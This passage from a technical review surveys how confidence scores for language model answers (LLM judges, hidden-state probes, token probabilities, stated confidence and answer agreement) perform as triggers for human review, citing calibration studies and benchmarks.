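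Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve this. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Smaller open models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones (0.07), but they were right only about 66% of the time. A smaller model paired with a leading one would therefore disagree with it on at least a quarter of cases, which is the problem Liu and colleagues had with gpt-4o-mini.

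Adding more judges may not help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another in 1,000 pairs. Kohli then compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of those, about 9%. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong. Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagree, so some of the 29 may be matters of opinion.

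Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined the high-confidence errors of JEV, a commercial judge model that returns only probabilities. When three language models graded the cases JEV had got most confidently wrong, 96% of their verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this agreement could come from the labels, because the human raters may have read the grading rules differently from all the models. Still, a second model is a poor safeguard against confident errors, so an organisation that relies on agreement between models needs to audit a sample of their unanimous verdicts.

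### Trust or Escalate

A single judge can also abstain when its confidence is low. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a way to set the cutoff so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. The judge compares two answers and picks the better one. To score the judge's confidence, the method prompts it up to five times, each time with examples of choices people have made, and averages the probabilities. If these runs, called "simulated annotators", disagree, the score is low.

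They then choose the cutoff on about 500 cases that people have labelled. They begin with a very high cutoff, count how often the accepted verdicts differ from the human labels, and calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. If the limit is below the target, they lower the cutoff and repeat, and they keep the last cutoff that passes. The guarantee is

$$P(\text{verdict matches people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

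where *λ* is the cutoff and *α* is the rate of disagreement the organisation will tolerate. It holds with a chosen probability, 90% in their experiments.

Suppose the target is 90% agreement and a cutoff accepts 100 of the labelled cases. The cutoff passes if there are at most five disagreements. Six is too many because, if the true disagreement rate were 10%, six or fewer would turn up about 12% of the time, and the method allows only a 10% risk. The same calculation for the 210 unanimous SQL verdicts, with about 10 errors, gives an upper limit of about 7% on the error rate for queries like those. The calculation starts from human labels, so it counts the errors that all the judges share.

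The margin for chance matters. On chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement, the method met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data and accepted 63% of cases. When Jung and colleagues took GPT-4's confidence at face value and set the cutoff at 0.85, they met the target in 0.1% of splits. When they used the lowest GPT-4 cutoff that met the target on the labelled cases, with no margin, they met it in 54% of splits.

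To save money, a small model judged each case first and passed it to a stronger one if unsure. The cases that every model declined were also harder for people. On average, 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on these cases, compared with 90% for accepted cases. An organisation that sends such cases to a single reviewer may therefore get a verdict that other reviewers would dispute.

### What has followed

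The method assumes that agreement with people rises with confidence. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption sometimes fails, even with simulated annotators. They trained a small separate model to rank the judge's verdicts, and this approach met the chosen target more often.

Others have tried to accept more verdicts. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) ask the judge about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and average the results, so a judge that favours the first answer gets a low confidence score. With a permitted error rate of 10%, the actual rate was just under 10%. Their guarantee is weaker than the one in *Trust or Escalate* because it holds on average over possible sets of labelled cases, so a particular set could produce a cutoff that misses the target. *Localize-Then-Decide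 Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the approach to choices among several answers by first narrowing them to a shortlist.

Li and colleagues tested a cheaper form of escalation, in which JEV sends its uncertain cases to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, JEV sent 31% to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets, JEV sent 74%, and the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy. They found that about 100 local labels could be enough to set the cutoff if it included a margin for chance. This margin reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

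These methods all compare answers, but a review trigger usually has to decide whether a single answer is right. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses a model to judge a single answer. If the judge cannot decide, it searches the web and tries again, and if it still cannot decide, it flags the answer for a person. Badshah and colleagues did not test the human step. On one set of factual questions, with a permitted error rate of 20%, one small judge could decide 7% of answers without searching and 82% with it. With a permitted error rate of 5%, none of the four small judges tested could decide more than 21% of answers on any set, and on several sets they decided almost none.

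## Eight confidence scores compared on the same answers

An LLM judge reads only the text a model produces. An organisation that runs the model on its own computers can also use the numbers the model computes as it writes. Alves and Vermeersch tested scores based on the text and scores based on these numbers in a study published in November 2026. They had one small model answer 10,705 questions, scored its answers in eight ways, and measured how many answers could be released without review using each score.

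The model was gemma-2-2b-it, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Nearly all the questions (10,541) came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the answer is a phrase from a given passage. The other 164 came from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, used here in multiple-choice form. For SQuAD, software marked an answer correct if it contained a reference answer or closely overlapped with one. The model got 81% right by these rules, which left about 2,000 wrong answers to detect with the scores.

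### What each score reads

For every token it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and uses it to predict the next token. In this model the list has 2,304 entries. The hidden-state predictor reads the list at the last token of the output. The model can only look backwards, so this is the one position that can reflect the whole passage, question and answer. The predictor puts each entry on a common scale (*z*), multiplies it by a learned weight (*w*), adds up the results with a constant (*b*), and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

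$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

Researchers call such a predictor a linear probe. Alves and Vermeersch fitted theirs on about 75,000 other answers that software had marked right or wrong. The fitting took under two minutes once the hidden states were saved.

Most companies that sell access to a model don't reveal its hidden states, so the study also includes three text-only predictors. A separate, smaller model turns the passage, question and answer into lists of numbers. A standard statistical method (logistic regression, a random forest or XGBoost) then learns from the same marked answers which combinations tend to be wrong.

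The other four scores need no training on marked answers:

- Token probability covers only the tokens of the answer itself. This choice matters a great deal. The model also had to write formatting and a longer explanation, and when Alves and Vermeersch averaged over the whole output, ROC-AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.64.
- The decision model is Laya, an open model of the same kind as JEV. It reads the passage, question and answer.
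- The LLM judge is the same small Gemma model in a second call. It writes a one-sentence reason and then a probability.
- Stated confidence is an extra field in the model's original output. Adding the field changed some answers, so Alves and Vermeersch graded this version separately. It was right 80% of the time.

### Coverage at 95% accuracy

For each score, Alves and Vermeersch looked for the lowest cutoff at which the accepted answers reached a target accuracy.

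| Score | ROC-AUC | ECE | Coverage at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state predictor | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text-only, random forest | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Text-only, XGBoost | 0.80 | 0.27 | 75.2% | 17.8% | 4.2% |
| Text-only, logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.23 | 74.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
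| Decision model | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| LLM judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If 95% of released answers must be correct, the hidden-state predictor would release 621 of every 1,000 answers, about 31 of them wrong. Reviewers would read the other 379, of which 43% are wrong. The random forest, the next best score, would leave them 773 answers to read, only 24% of them wrong, and stated confidence would leave all 1,000.

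Four of the scores have a ROC-AUC of 0.80, but their coverage at 95% accuracy ranges from 9.0% to 22.7%. ROC-AUC averages over all possible cutoffs, while coverage at a strict accuracy target depends on the answers with the highest scores. If a few per cent of those are wrong, the cutoff has to rise until it accepts almost no answers. The clearest case is the decision model, whose coverage falls from 57.3% at 90% accuracy to 0.2% at 95%.

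A cutoff can look better than it is when it is tested on the same answers used to choose it. Alves and Vermeersch therefore also chose each cutoff on nine-tenths of the answers and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. The hidden-state predictor's coverage at the 95% accuracy target barely changed (61.9%), and its accepted answers still met the target. When the logistic regression's cutoff was chosen for 97% accuracy, only 94.2% of its accepted answers were right, so the error rate among them was nearly twice the intended 3%. Alves and Vermeersch give no guarantee on the error rate for either score.

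Alves and Vermeersch conclude that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model can report when asked. Comparing the hidden-state predictor with the judge overstates this difference, because the predictor was trained on 75,000 marked answers and the judge on none. The text-only predictors are a better comparison because they use the same text as the judge and the same training data as the hidden-state predictor. Their ROC-AUC of 0.80 is halfway between the judge's 0.72 and the hidden-state predictor's 0.88, so roughly half of the advantage seems to come from training on marked answers and half from access to the hidden state.

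### Low calibration error, no usable cutoff

Stated confidence has one of the lowest expected calibration errors (ECE) in the table, and the hidden-state predictor's is three times as high. A buyer who chose a score by ECE would pick one that can't be used to release any answers at 90% accuracy.

The three-part split of the Brier score described earlier, known as Murphy's decomposition, explains how this can happen. With outputs sorted into bins as for ECE, and with *ȳ* as the overall accuracy, it is

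$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(b)-\mathrm{acc}(b)\bigr)^2 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(b)-\bar{y}\bigr)^2 + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

The first term is the calibration error, a squared version of what ECE measures. The second is resolution, and the third is uncertainty, which is about 0.16 here.

| Score | Calibration error (squared) | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
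|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state predictor | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Token probability | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Decision model | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| LLM judge | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The square root of the resolution measures how far a bin's accuracy typically is from the overall accuracy. It is about 25 percentage points for the hidden-state predictor and about 11 for stated confidence. Stated confidence scores are close to the model's overall accuracy, which keeps ECE low, but they do little to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones.

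The Brier score alone would also mislead the buyer. Giving every answer a score of 0.81 would produce a Brier score of about 0.16, the same as the hidden-state predictor's, because the predictor's poor calibration cancels its good resolution.

Stated confidence has a further problem, which Alves and Vermeersch call score collapse. Across all 10,705 answers it took only 8 distinct values, and nearly all the answers had the same one. The judge's scores took 13 distinct values. A cutoff can only separate answers with different scores, so these two scores offer very few places to put one. Even the answers with the highest stated confidence were less than 90% accurate. The roughly 50 answers with the judge's top scores were at least 97% accurate, but including the next value down brought accuracy below 90%, so the judge's coverage is 0.5% at all three targets.

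Spreading the scores out would not be enough to fix this. The decision model's scores are continuous and well calibrated, but their resolution is no better than the judge's.

### What rescaling can repair

The hidden-state predictor's scores are too low, partly because Alves and Vermeersch gave each correct training answer about a third of the weight of a wrong one. They did this to balance the two groups, since about three-quarters of the training answers were correct. The weighting divides the predicted odds of being correct by about three, so an answer with a 75% chance of being right gets a score near 0.5. It was also easier for a test answer to count as correct, because test questions had 1.7 reference answers on average, while training questions had one. When Alves and Vermeersch marked the test answers against a single reference, the squared calibration error fell by about half.

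Platt scaling corrects this kind of error with two numbers, *a* and *b*, fitted on answers already marked right or wrong:

$$s_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + b)}}$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.1, for example, the formula triples the odds, which would undo the effect of the training weights. It raises a score of 0.53 to 0.77 and 0.90 to 0.96. In the study, Platt scaling cut the hidden-state predictor's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006. It also brought the ECE of every other score to 0.02 or less, so the scores then differed almost entirely in resolution.

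But rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so the ranking is no better than before. The hidden-state predictor reached 95% accuracy at a cutoff of 0.53. After the rescaling in the example, a cutoff of 0.77 would accept exactly the same answers. Stated confidence would still have 8 values.

*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing with answers from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. Platt scaling cut the ECE of these models' stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.034 but left its ROC-AUC at 0.610. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, raised ROC-AUC slightly, to 0.644. It can merge neighbouring scores, which helps if they were in the wrong order, but it can't separate answers that had the same score.

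*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of error that rescaling doesn't remove. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, but only 80% are right, and all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. Changing every score to 0.8 makes calibration perfect and lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is due to answers with the unit error getting the same confidence as the rest. A predictor that recognised those answers would bring the Brier score to zero, but it would need information other than the confidence score.

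The test used four small models and two sets of questions. A predictor that used hidden states and the probabilities of the answer options had a lower Brier score than the best rescaling based on those probabilities for all four models on one set and for one model on the other. The gains were modest, between 0.010 and 0.017.

Rescaling can still help when an organisation has no marked answers from a new kind of task. Dey and colleagues trained a correctness predictor on an old task, applied it to unmarked answers from a new one, and fitted the rescaling to its predictions. In six changes of task or difficulty, this lowered the mean squared error of the scores by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with a rescaling fitted on the old task. Using the predictor's own output as the score worked even better in all six.

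Improving a confidence score's calibration can make a review trigger useless if nobody adjusts the cutoff. In one test on maths problems, a cutoff of 0.90 accepted 73% of a Qwen model's answers. Rescaling lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the same cutoff accepted none.

### Six unseen datasets

Alves and Vermeersch then applied the scores to 8,724 questions from six datasets that they had not used for training. The datasets covered biomedical abstracts, film plots, school textbooks, English exams, reading questions that require arithmetic, and simple facts about people and things. The model got 65% of the answers right.

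The hidden-state predictor still ranked answers better than any other score on each of the six datasets. Its ROC-AUC on the pooled answers fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. But its coverage at 95% accuracy fell from 62.1% to 20.7%, even though Alves and Vermeersch chose a new cutoff on the new answers, which is the most favourable case. No other score had coverage above 0.4%.

The model's lower accuracy explains much of why coverage fell a lot while ROC-AUC fell only a little. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, the cutoff has to accept right answers at about 4.6 times the rate of wrong ones when 81% of all answers are right, and at 10 times the rate when 65% are. On the new datasets, the cutoff that met this target accepted about 30% of the right answers and 3% of the wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch also found that the scores themselves shifted, and they say they can't separate the two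 effects with their data.

An organisation that kept its old cutoff would instead see a higher error rate among the answers it accepted. At a cutoff of 0.5, the hidden-state predictor's accepted-error rate was 5% on the original datasets and 12% on the new ones. The model's lower accuracy alone would have raised the rate to about 11%, even if the same shares of right and wrong answers had passed the cutoff as before. Results varied widely between datasets. Based on the published figures, about 82% of answers to the simple factual questions passed this cutoff, but only 15% of answers about textbooks did. On the arithmetic questions, a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong.

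Other studies also found that hidden-state predictors lose accuracy on new data, though not always:

- Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of internal signal on seven datasets. Predictors that read raw hidden states were among the best on familiar data but lost much of their advantage on other datasets, especially when the type of question changed. More complex predictors generally did worse on new data than linear ones.
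- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the outcome depended on the model. On new datasets, a predictor for a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. The predictors for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse, on average, than that guess.
- *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports good transfer in both directions between two sets of maths problems, one of them much harder than the other.

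Like SQuAD, all six new datasets in the Egen study include a passage to read. A company that moved its review trigger from extracting facts to a task like drafting advice would be making a bigger change than any the study tested.

### One small model, mostly one dataset

SQuAD supplied 98.5% of the answers in the main comparison. On the 164 TruthfulQA answers, where the model had no passage to draw on, the judge had a ROC-AUC of 0.66 and the hidden-state predictor 0.62. The sample is too small to show which is better, so the study doesn't establish whether the hidden-state predictor keeps its lead when a model answers from memory.

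The judge and stated confidence both depend on how well a 2-billion-parameter model can assess its own answers. Larger models may do better, and an organisation could use a stronger model as the judge. The zero for stated confidence is therefore a result for this model, not for the method in general.

The authors' employer, Egen AI, funded the study and has a commercial interest in the subject. Their code is not public, but they describe the prompts, settings and marking rules in enough detail for others to repeat the work with public data and models.

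Organisations may not need 75,000 marked answers, which few of them have. Srey and colleagues found that simple hidden-state predictors became useful with about 128 to 256 marked answers, and that further labels brought modest gains. Predictors trained on an LLM judge's verdicts also did better than those trained on word overlap with a reference answer, which is close to the marking method Alves and Vermeersch used.

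Text-only predictors can also be much better than the three in the Egen study. Hayes and colleagues trained a language model for the task, using about 32,000 answers from seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. On the test where stated confidence had a ROC-AUC of 0.61, their predictor reached 0.86. On thirteen models it had not seen in training, among them GPT-6 Astra, it averaged 0.81. They checked its calibration on four of these thirteen and found it poor, but Platt scaling with 100 marked answers cut the average ECE from 0.26 to 0.08.

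The benchmark questions were hard, and the models got only about half of them right, so coverage was low. At 95% accuracy, the predictor could release 14% to 21% of answers, depending on the model. Its inputs also included the names of the benchmark and the model that wrote the answer. Without those names, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.81. A company's own requests don't come with a benchmark name, so 0.81 is probably a better guide to the performance the company could expect.

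### Agreement among repeated answers

Alves and Vermeersch left out agreement among repeated answers because of the computation it requires. Every score they tested needs at most one extra pass through a model. Semantic entropy, a common way to measure agreement, groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. It usually requires 5 to 20 answers per question, according to *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026).

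Semantic entropy might have done well in the Egen study's comparison. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared it with a hidden-state predictor on trivia questions. Semantic entropy had the higher ROC-AUC for a Llama model (0.88 against 0.81) and for Ministral (0.82 against 0.75). The hidden-state predictor was better for Qwen (0.89 against 0.84), and the two tied for Gemma. However, this predictor used the hidden state from before the model answered, so it had less information than the predictor in the Egen study.

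Agreement scores can also collapse onto a few values. Sethi (2026) points out in *Consistency Is Not Correction* that checking an answer against three others gives only four possible scores: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the answers mean the same thing. Phillips and colleagues found many Qwen answers that scored exactly zero, some right and some wrong, and no cutoff can separate them. The hidden-state predictor gave these answers different scores, and combining the two methods generally worked better than semantic entropy alone, particularly at strict accuracy targets.

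A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a university course had collected, 50 per question in each run. On graduate-level science questions, the most common answer from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, was right 48% of the time. Accepting only the cases where at least 80% of the answers agreed would have kept 77% of cases and raised accuracy to only 52%.

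The signal was more useful for some other models. In a small follow-up with 48 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time overall and 80% of the time when its answers agreed. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 58% and 64%.

Hayes and colleagues found that the type of question matters as well. They had a small Llama model answer each question ten times. Semantic entropy had a ROC-AUC of 0.74 on trivia but 0.48 on hard reasoning questions, slightly worse than chance, and using 40 answers per question gave the same result. Step-by-step reasoning may add to the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that it makes a model's errors more consistent.

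If an organisation does pay for repeated answers, it can get a more useful confidence score by using both the agreement between the answers and the model's stated confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested this with three open models on 17 tasks. These models write out long reasoning before they answer, so each extra answer is expensive. The table gives the average ROC-AUC.

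| Score | Maths | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, two answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

The combined score is the average of agreement and stated confidence, and with two answers it did better than either score did with eight. With two answers, agreement can take only two values, and stated confidence helps to distinguish answers that have the same agreement value.

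Agreement is better for finding doubtful answers than for fixing them. In one of Sethi's tests, a small Qwen model answered reworded versions of each prompt, and the software replaced original answers that the rewordings didn't reproduce. Agreement ranked the original answers almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99, but the replacements changed no outcomes, and the process took 4.32 times as many model calls. A review trigger could still use that ranking, since a person would supply the correction.

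The number of answers sampled can also vary by question. In a simulation on the answers in his collection, Ding stopped sampling once a consensus emerged. This took about 20 answers per question instead of 50, and the error rate stayed the same.

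## How well leading models state their own confidence

In the Egen study, no cutoff on the model's stated confidence could yield released answers that were 90% accurate, but the model had only 2 billion parameters. Whether stated confidence is reliable matters more for large commercial models, where it is often the only inexpensive score available.

Researchers have been asking models to state their confidence as a number since at least 2022. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) credit Kadavath and colleagues and Lin, Hilton and Evans with showing in 2022 that models could state well-calibrated confidence under the right prompt. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was often too high, but that calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

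### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. The first author wrote the questions by hand, and the team keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning questions describe a physical scene, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom that someone turns upside down on a table.
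- High-precision maths questions take several steps, and one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong answer.
- Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable questions ask about things that nobody could work out without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

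Each model went through the questions three times. It had to pick one of four options and give a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that its answer was correct. The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who picked options at random and always said 25% would score

$$0.25 \times (0.25 - 1)^2 + 0.75 \times (0.25 - 0)^2 = 0.1875$$

The table shows eight of the models and a human volunteer. The last column is the Brier score each would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

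| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
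| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser, but this comparison favors the guesser, because an answer with a 25% chance of being right is more predictable than one with a 60% chance. The last column is a fairer test. Only three models fail it: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and, narrowly, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The confidence these three stated was no more useful for triggering review than a constant.

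Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that it was not the best calibrated. Its Brier score matches that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places, and both scores varied by more than that between runs. The two models differ more clearly in the last column, where Opus beat its constant by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040, so more of Gemini's good score comes from being right more often.

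Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better. Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models, had by far the worst score. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the high ones were often wrong. If an organisation moves to a cheaper model from the same family, its review trigger could therefore stop working even though its own software has not changed.

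### Unknowable questions, reasoning effort and one volunteer

When a four-option question is unknowable, a model should pick an option and state about 25% confidence. The better models did roughly that, but they were right more than a quarter of the time, so they were underconfident on these questions. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it tells the model that 25 means "guessing randomly among the 4 options". This underconfidence does little harm in a review trigger, since a person should see those answers anyway.

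The unknowable questions also make the benchmark easier than most real work. The last column of the table is the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition, so the resolution of Opus 4.6's stated confidence must be at least 0.182 − 0.103 = 0.079. The small Gemma model in the Egen study had a resolution of 0.012. But if Opus got, say, 30% of the unknowable questions right and 91% of the others, telling those two groups apart would alone give a resolution of about 0.07. An insurer's claim letters contain few questions as clearly unanswerable as the one about the colour of a kiosk. The insurer's trigger has to find the wrong dates among letters that all look readable, and a good overall score on ConfidenceBench is weak evidence that a model can do that.

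Three of the 15 entries are the same GPT-5 model at different settings for how much it reasons before answering. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Accuracy changed little (75% to 77%), so most of the gain from low to standard came from better confidence estimates. The difference between standard and high is smaller than the variation between runs.

The human baseline is one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question. This person's Brier score of 0.105 is close to the best models', and their gain over always stating the same confidence was the largest in the table. But one person can't represent people in general, and the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The volunteer's accuracy in the four categories (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) averages 66%, while the published average is 70.5%.

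### Overconfident on hard tasks, underconfident on easy ones

On ConfidenceBench, harder questions also differ in topic from easier ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. It was one of six question sets in a preregistered study, meaning they published their analysis plan in advance. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

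Across the question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. But on science trivia and school reading tests, all except the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did well and were underconfident.

LifeEval gives a model a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and states its confidence that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability. A prediction for a man who has already lived to 80 is nearly certain to be within 20 years of the truth, while a prediction based only on sex will usually miss by more than one year.

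With the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, but the actual probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. It appears whenever confidence changes with difficulty, but less than accuracy does.

The models' predictions were almost equally good. Even a perfect forecaster would succeed only 56.8% of the time on these questions, and most of the models came within four points of that. They differed much more in their stated confidence:

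| | Actual probability | Stated confidence | ECE | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.94 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.48 |

Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, stated about 80% confidence on average, and this barely changed as the task got harder. The reasoning models gave more varied scores than the chat models, which allows more possible cutoffs for triggering human review. About 61% of the reasoning models' scores were multiples of five, compared with 91% for the chat models.

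LifeEval is an unusual task, and the models may have seen the life tables in training, but the hard-easy effect is still a problem for a review trigger. Suppose the insurer tests its model on typed letters, finds it slightly underconfident, and rescales the scores upwards. If handwritten letters then arrive, accuracy drops a lot but stated confidence drops only a little. The rescaling makes this worse by raising scores that were already too high. The insurer would need a separate check, and perhaps a separate cutoff, for each kind of letter.

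### Measurements of newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have released several models since those tested in ConfidenceBench. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' recent reports, so the evidence on newer models comes from small outside studies.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports tests of models from several leading laboratories. Sánchez works at the company Toryx and argues that people should rely on traceable sources instead of a model's confidence. One test used images of charts and tables and had 34 questions, each in three versions.

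| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated here and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly overconfident, though Gemini shared the best score on ConfidenceBench. These averages don't show whether a model was less confident when it was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol gave three wrong answers out of 102, and it could have stated 98% confidence in those three as well and still averaged 97.9%.

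In Sánchez's main test, which was harder, the models searched folders of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, either with only the relevant files or with many irrelevant ones mixed in. The irrelevant files cut accuracy from 85% to 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 89% to 78% for Fable 5 and from 83% to 79% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Sánchez, stated confidence was the same whether an answer was right or wrong. If so, a review trigger based on stated confidence could not have picked out the additional errors.

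A more capable version of the same OpenAI model was far too optimistic about its ability in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers removed conjectures that somebody had already settled or that had no clear true-or-false form, leaving 87.

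The model's average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions across the 87 problems, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% for every problem. The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). The ROC-AUC was 0.71.

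That last figure is imprecise because it rests on only nine successes, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 0.9. Several of the solutions also used the same argument, which weakens the evidence further. The selection of problems exaggerates the overconfidence, because a list of problems with high forecasts will contain many that the model overrated. The model also made these forecasts before any work began, whereas a review trigger scores a finished output. The study still clearly shows useful ranking with very poor calibration, because the model solved three of the nine problems with forecasts of 80% or more.

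*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared older and newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models as judges of whether a text is faithful to its source. The newer models' verdicts were more consistent with the confidence they stated. This removes one source of confusion, although a verdict and a confidence score can agree and both be wrong.

### Changing the prompt changes the number

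Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with five versions of each prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with ten options per question, the five models they studied most closely were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than the token probabilities for the same answers. On easier tests, stated confidence and token probabilities had similar calibration errors, and stated confidence sometimes had the lower error.

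When Karmakar and Chatterjee reworded the prompt to ask for a percentage instead of a decimal, every model still stated far more confidence than its accuracy justified. However, the wording could stop a model from giving a usable number. After one rephrasing of the task, software could read a confidence value in fewer than 5% of Mistral-7B's replies on three of the five datasets, whereas with most other phrasings it could read one in the great majority of replies.

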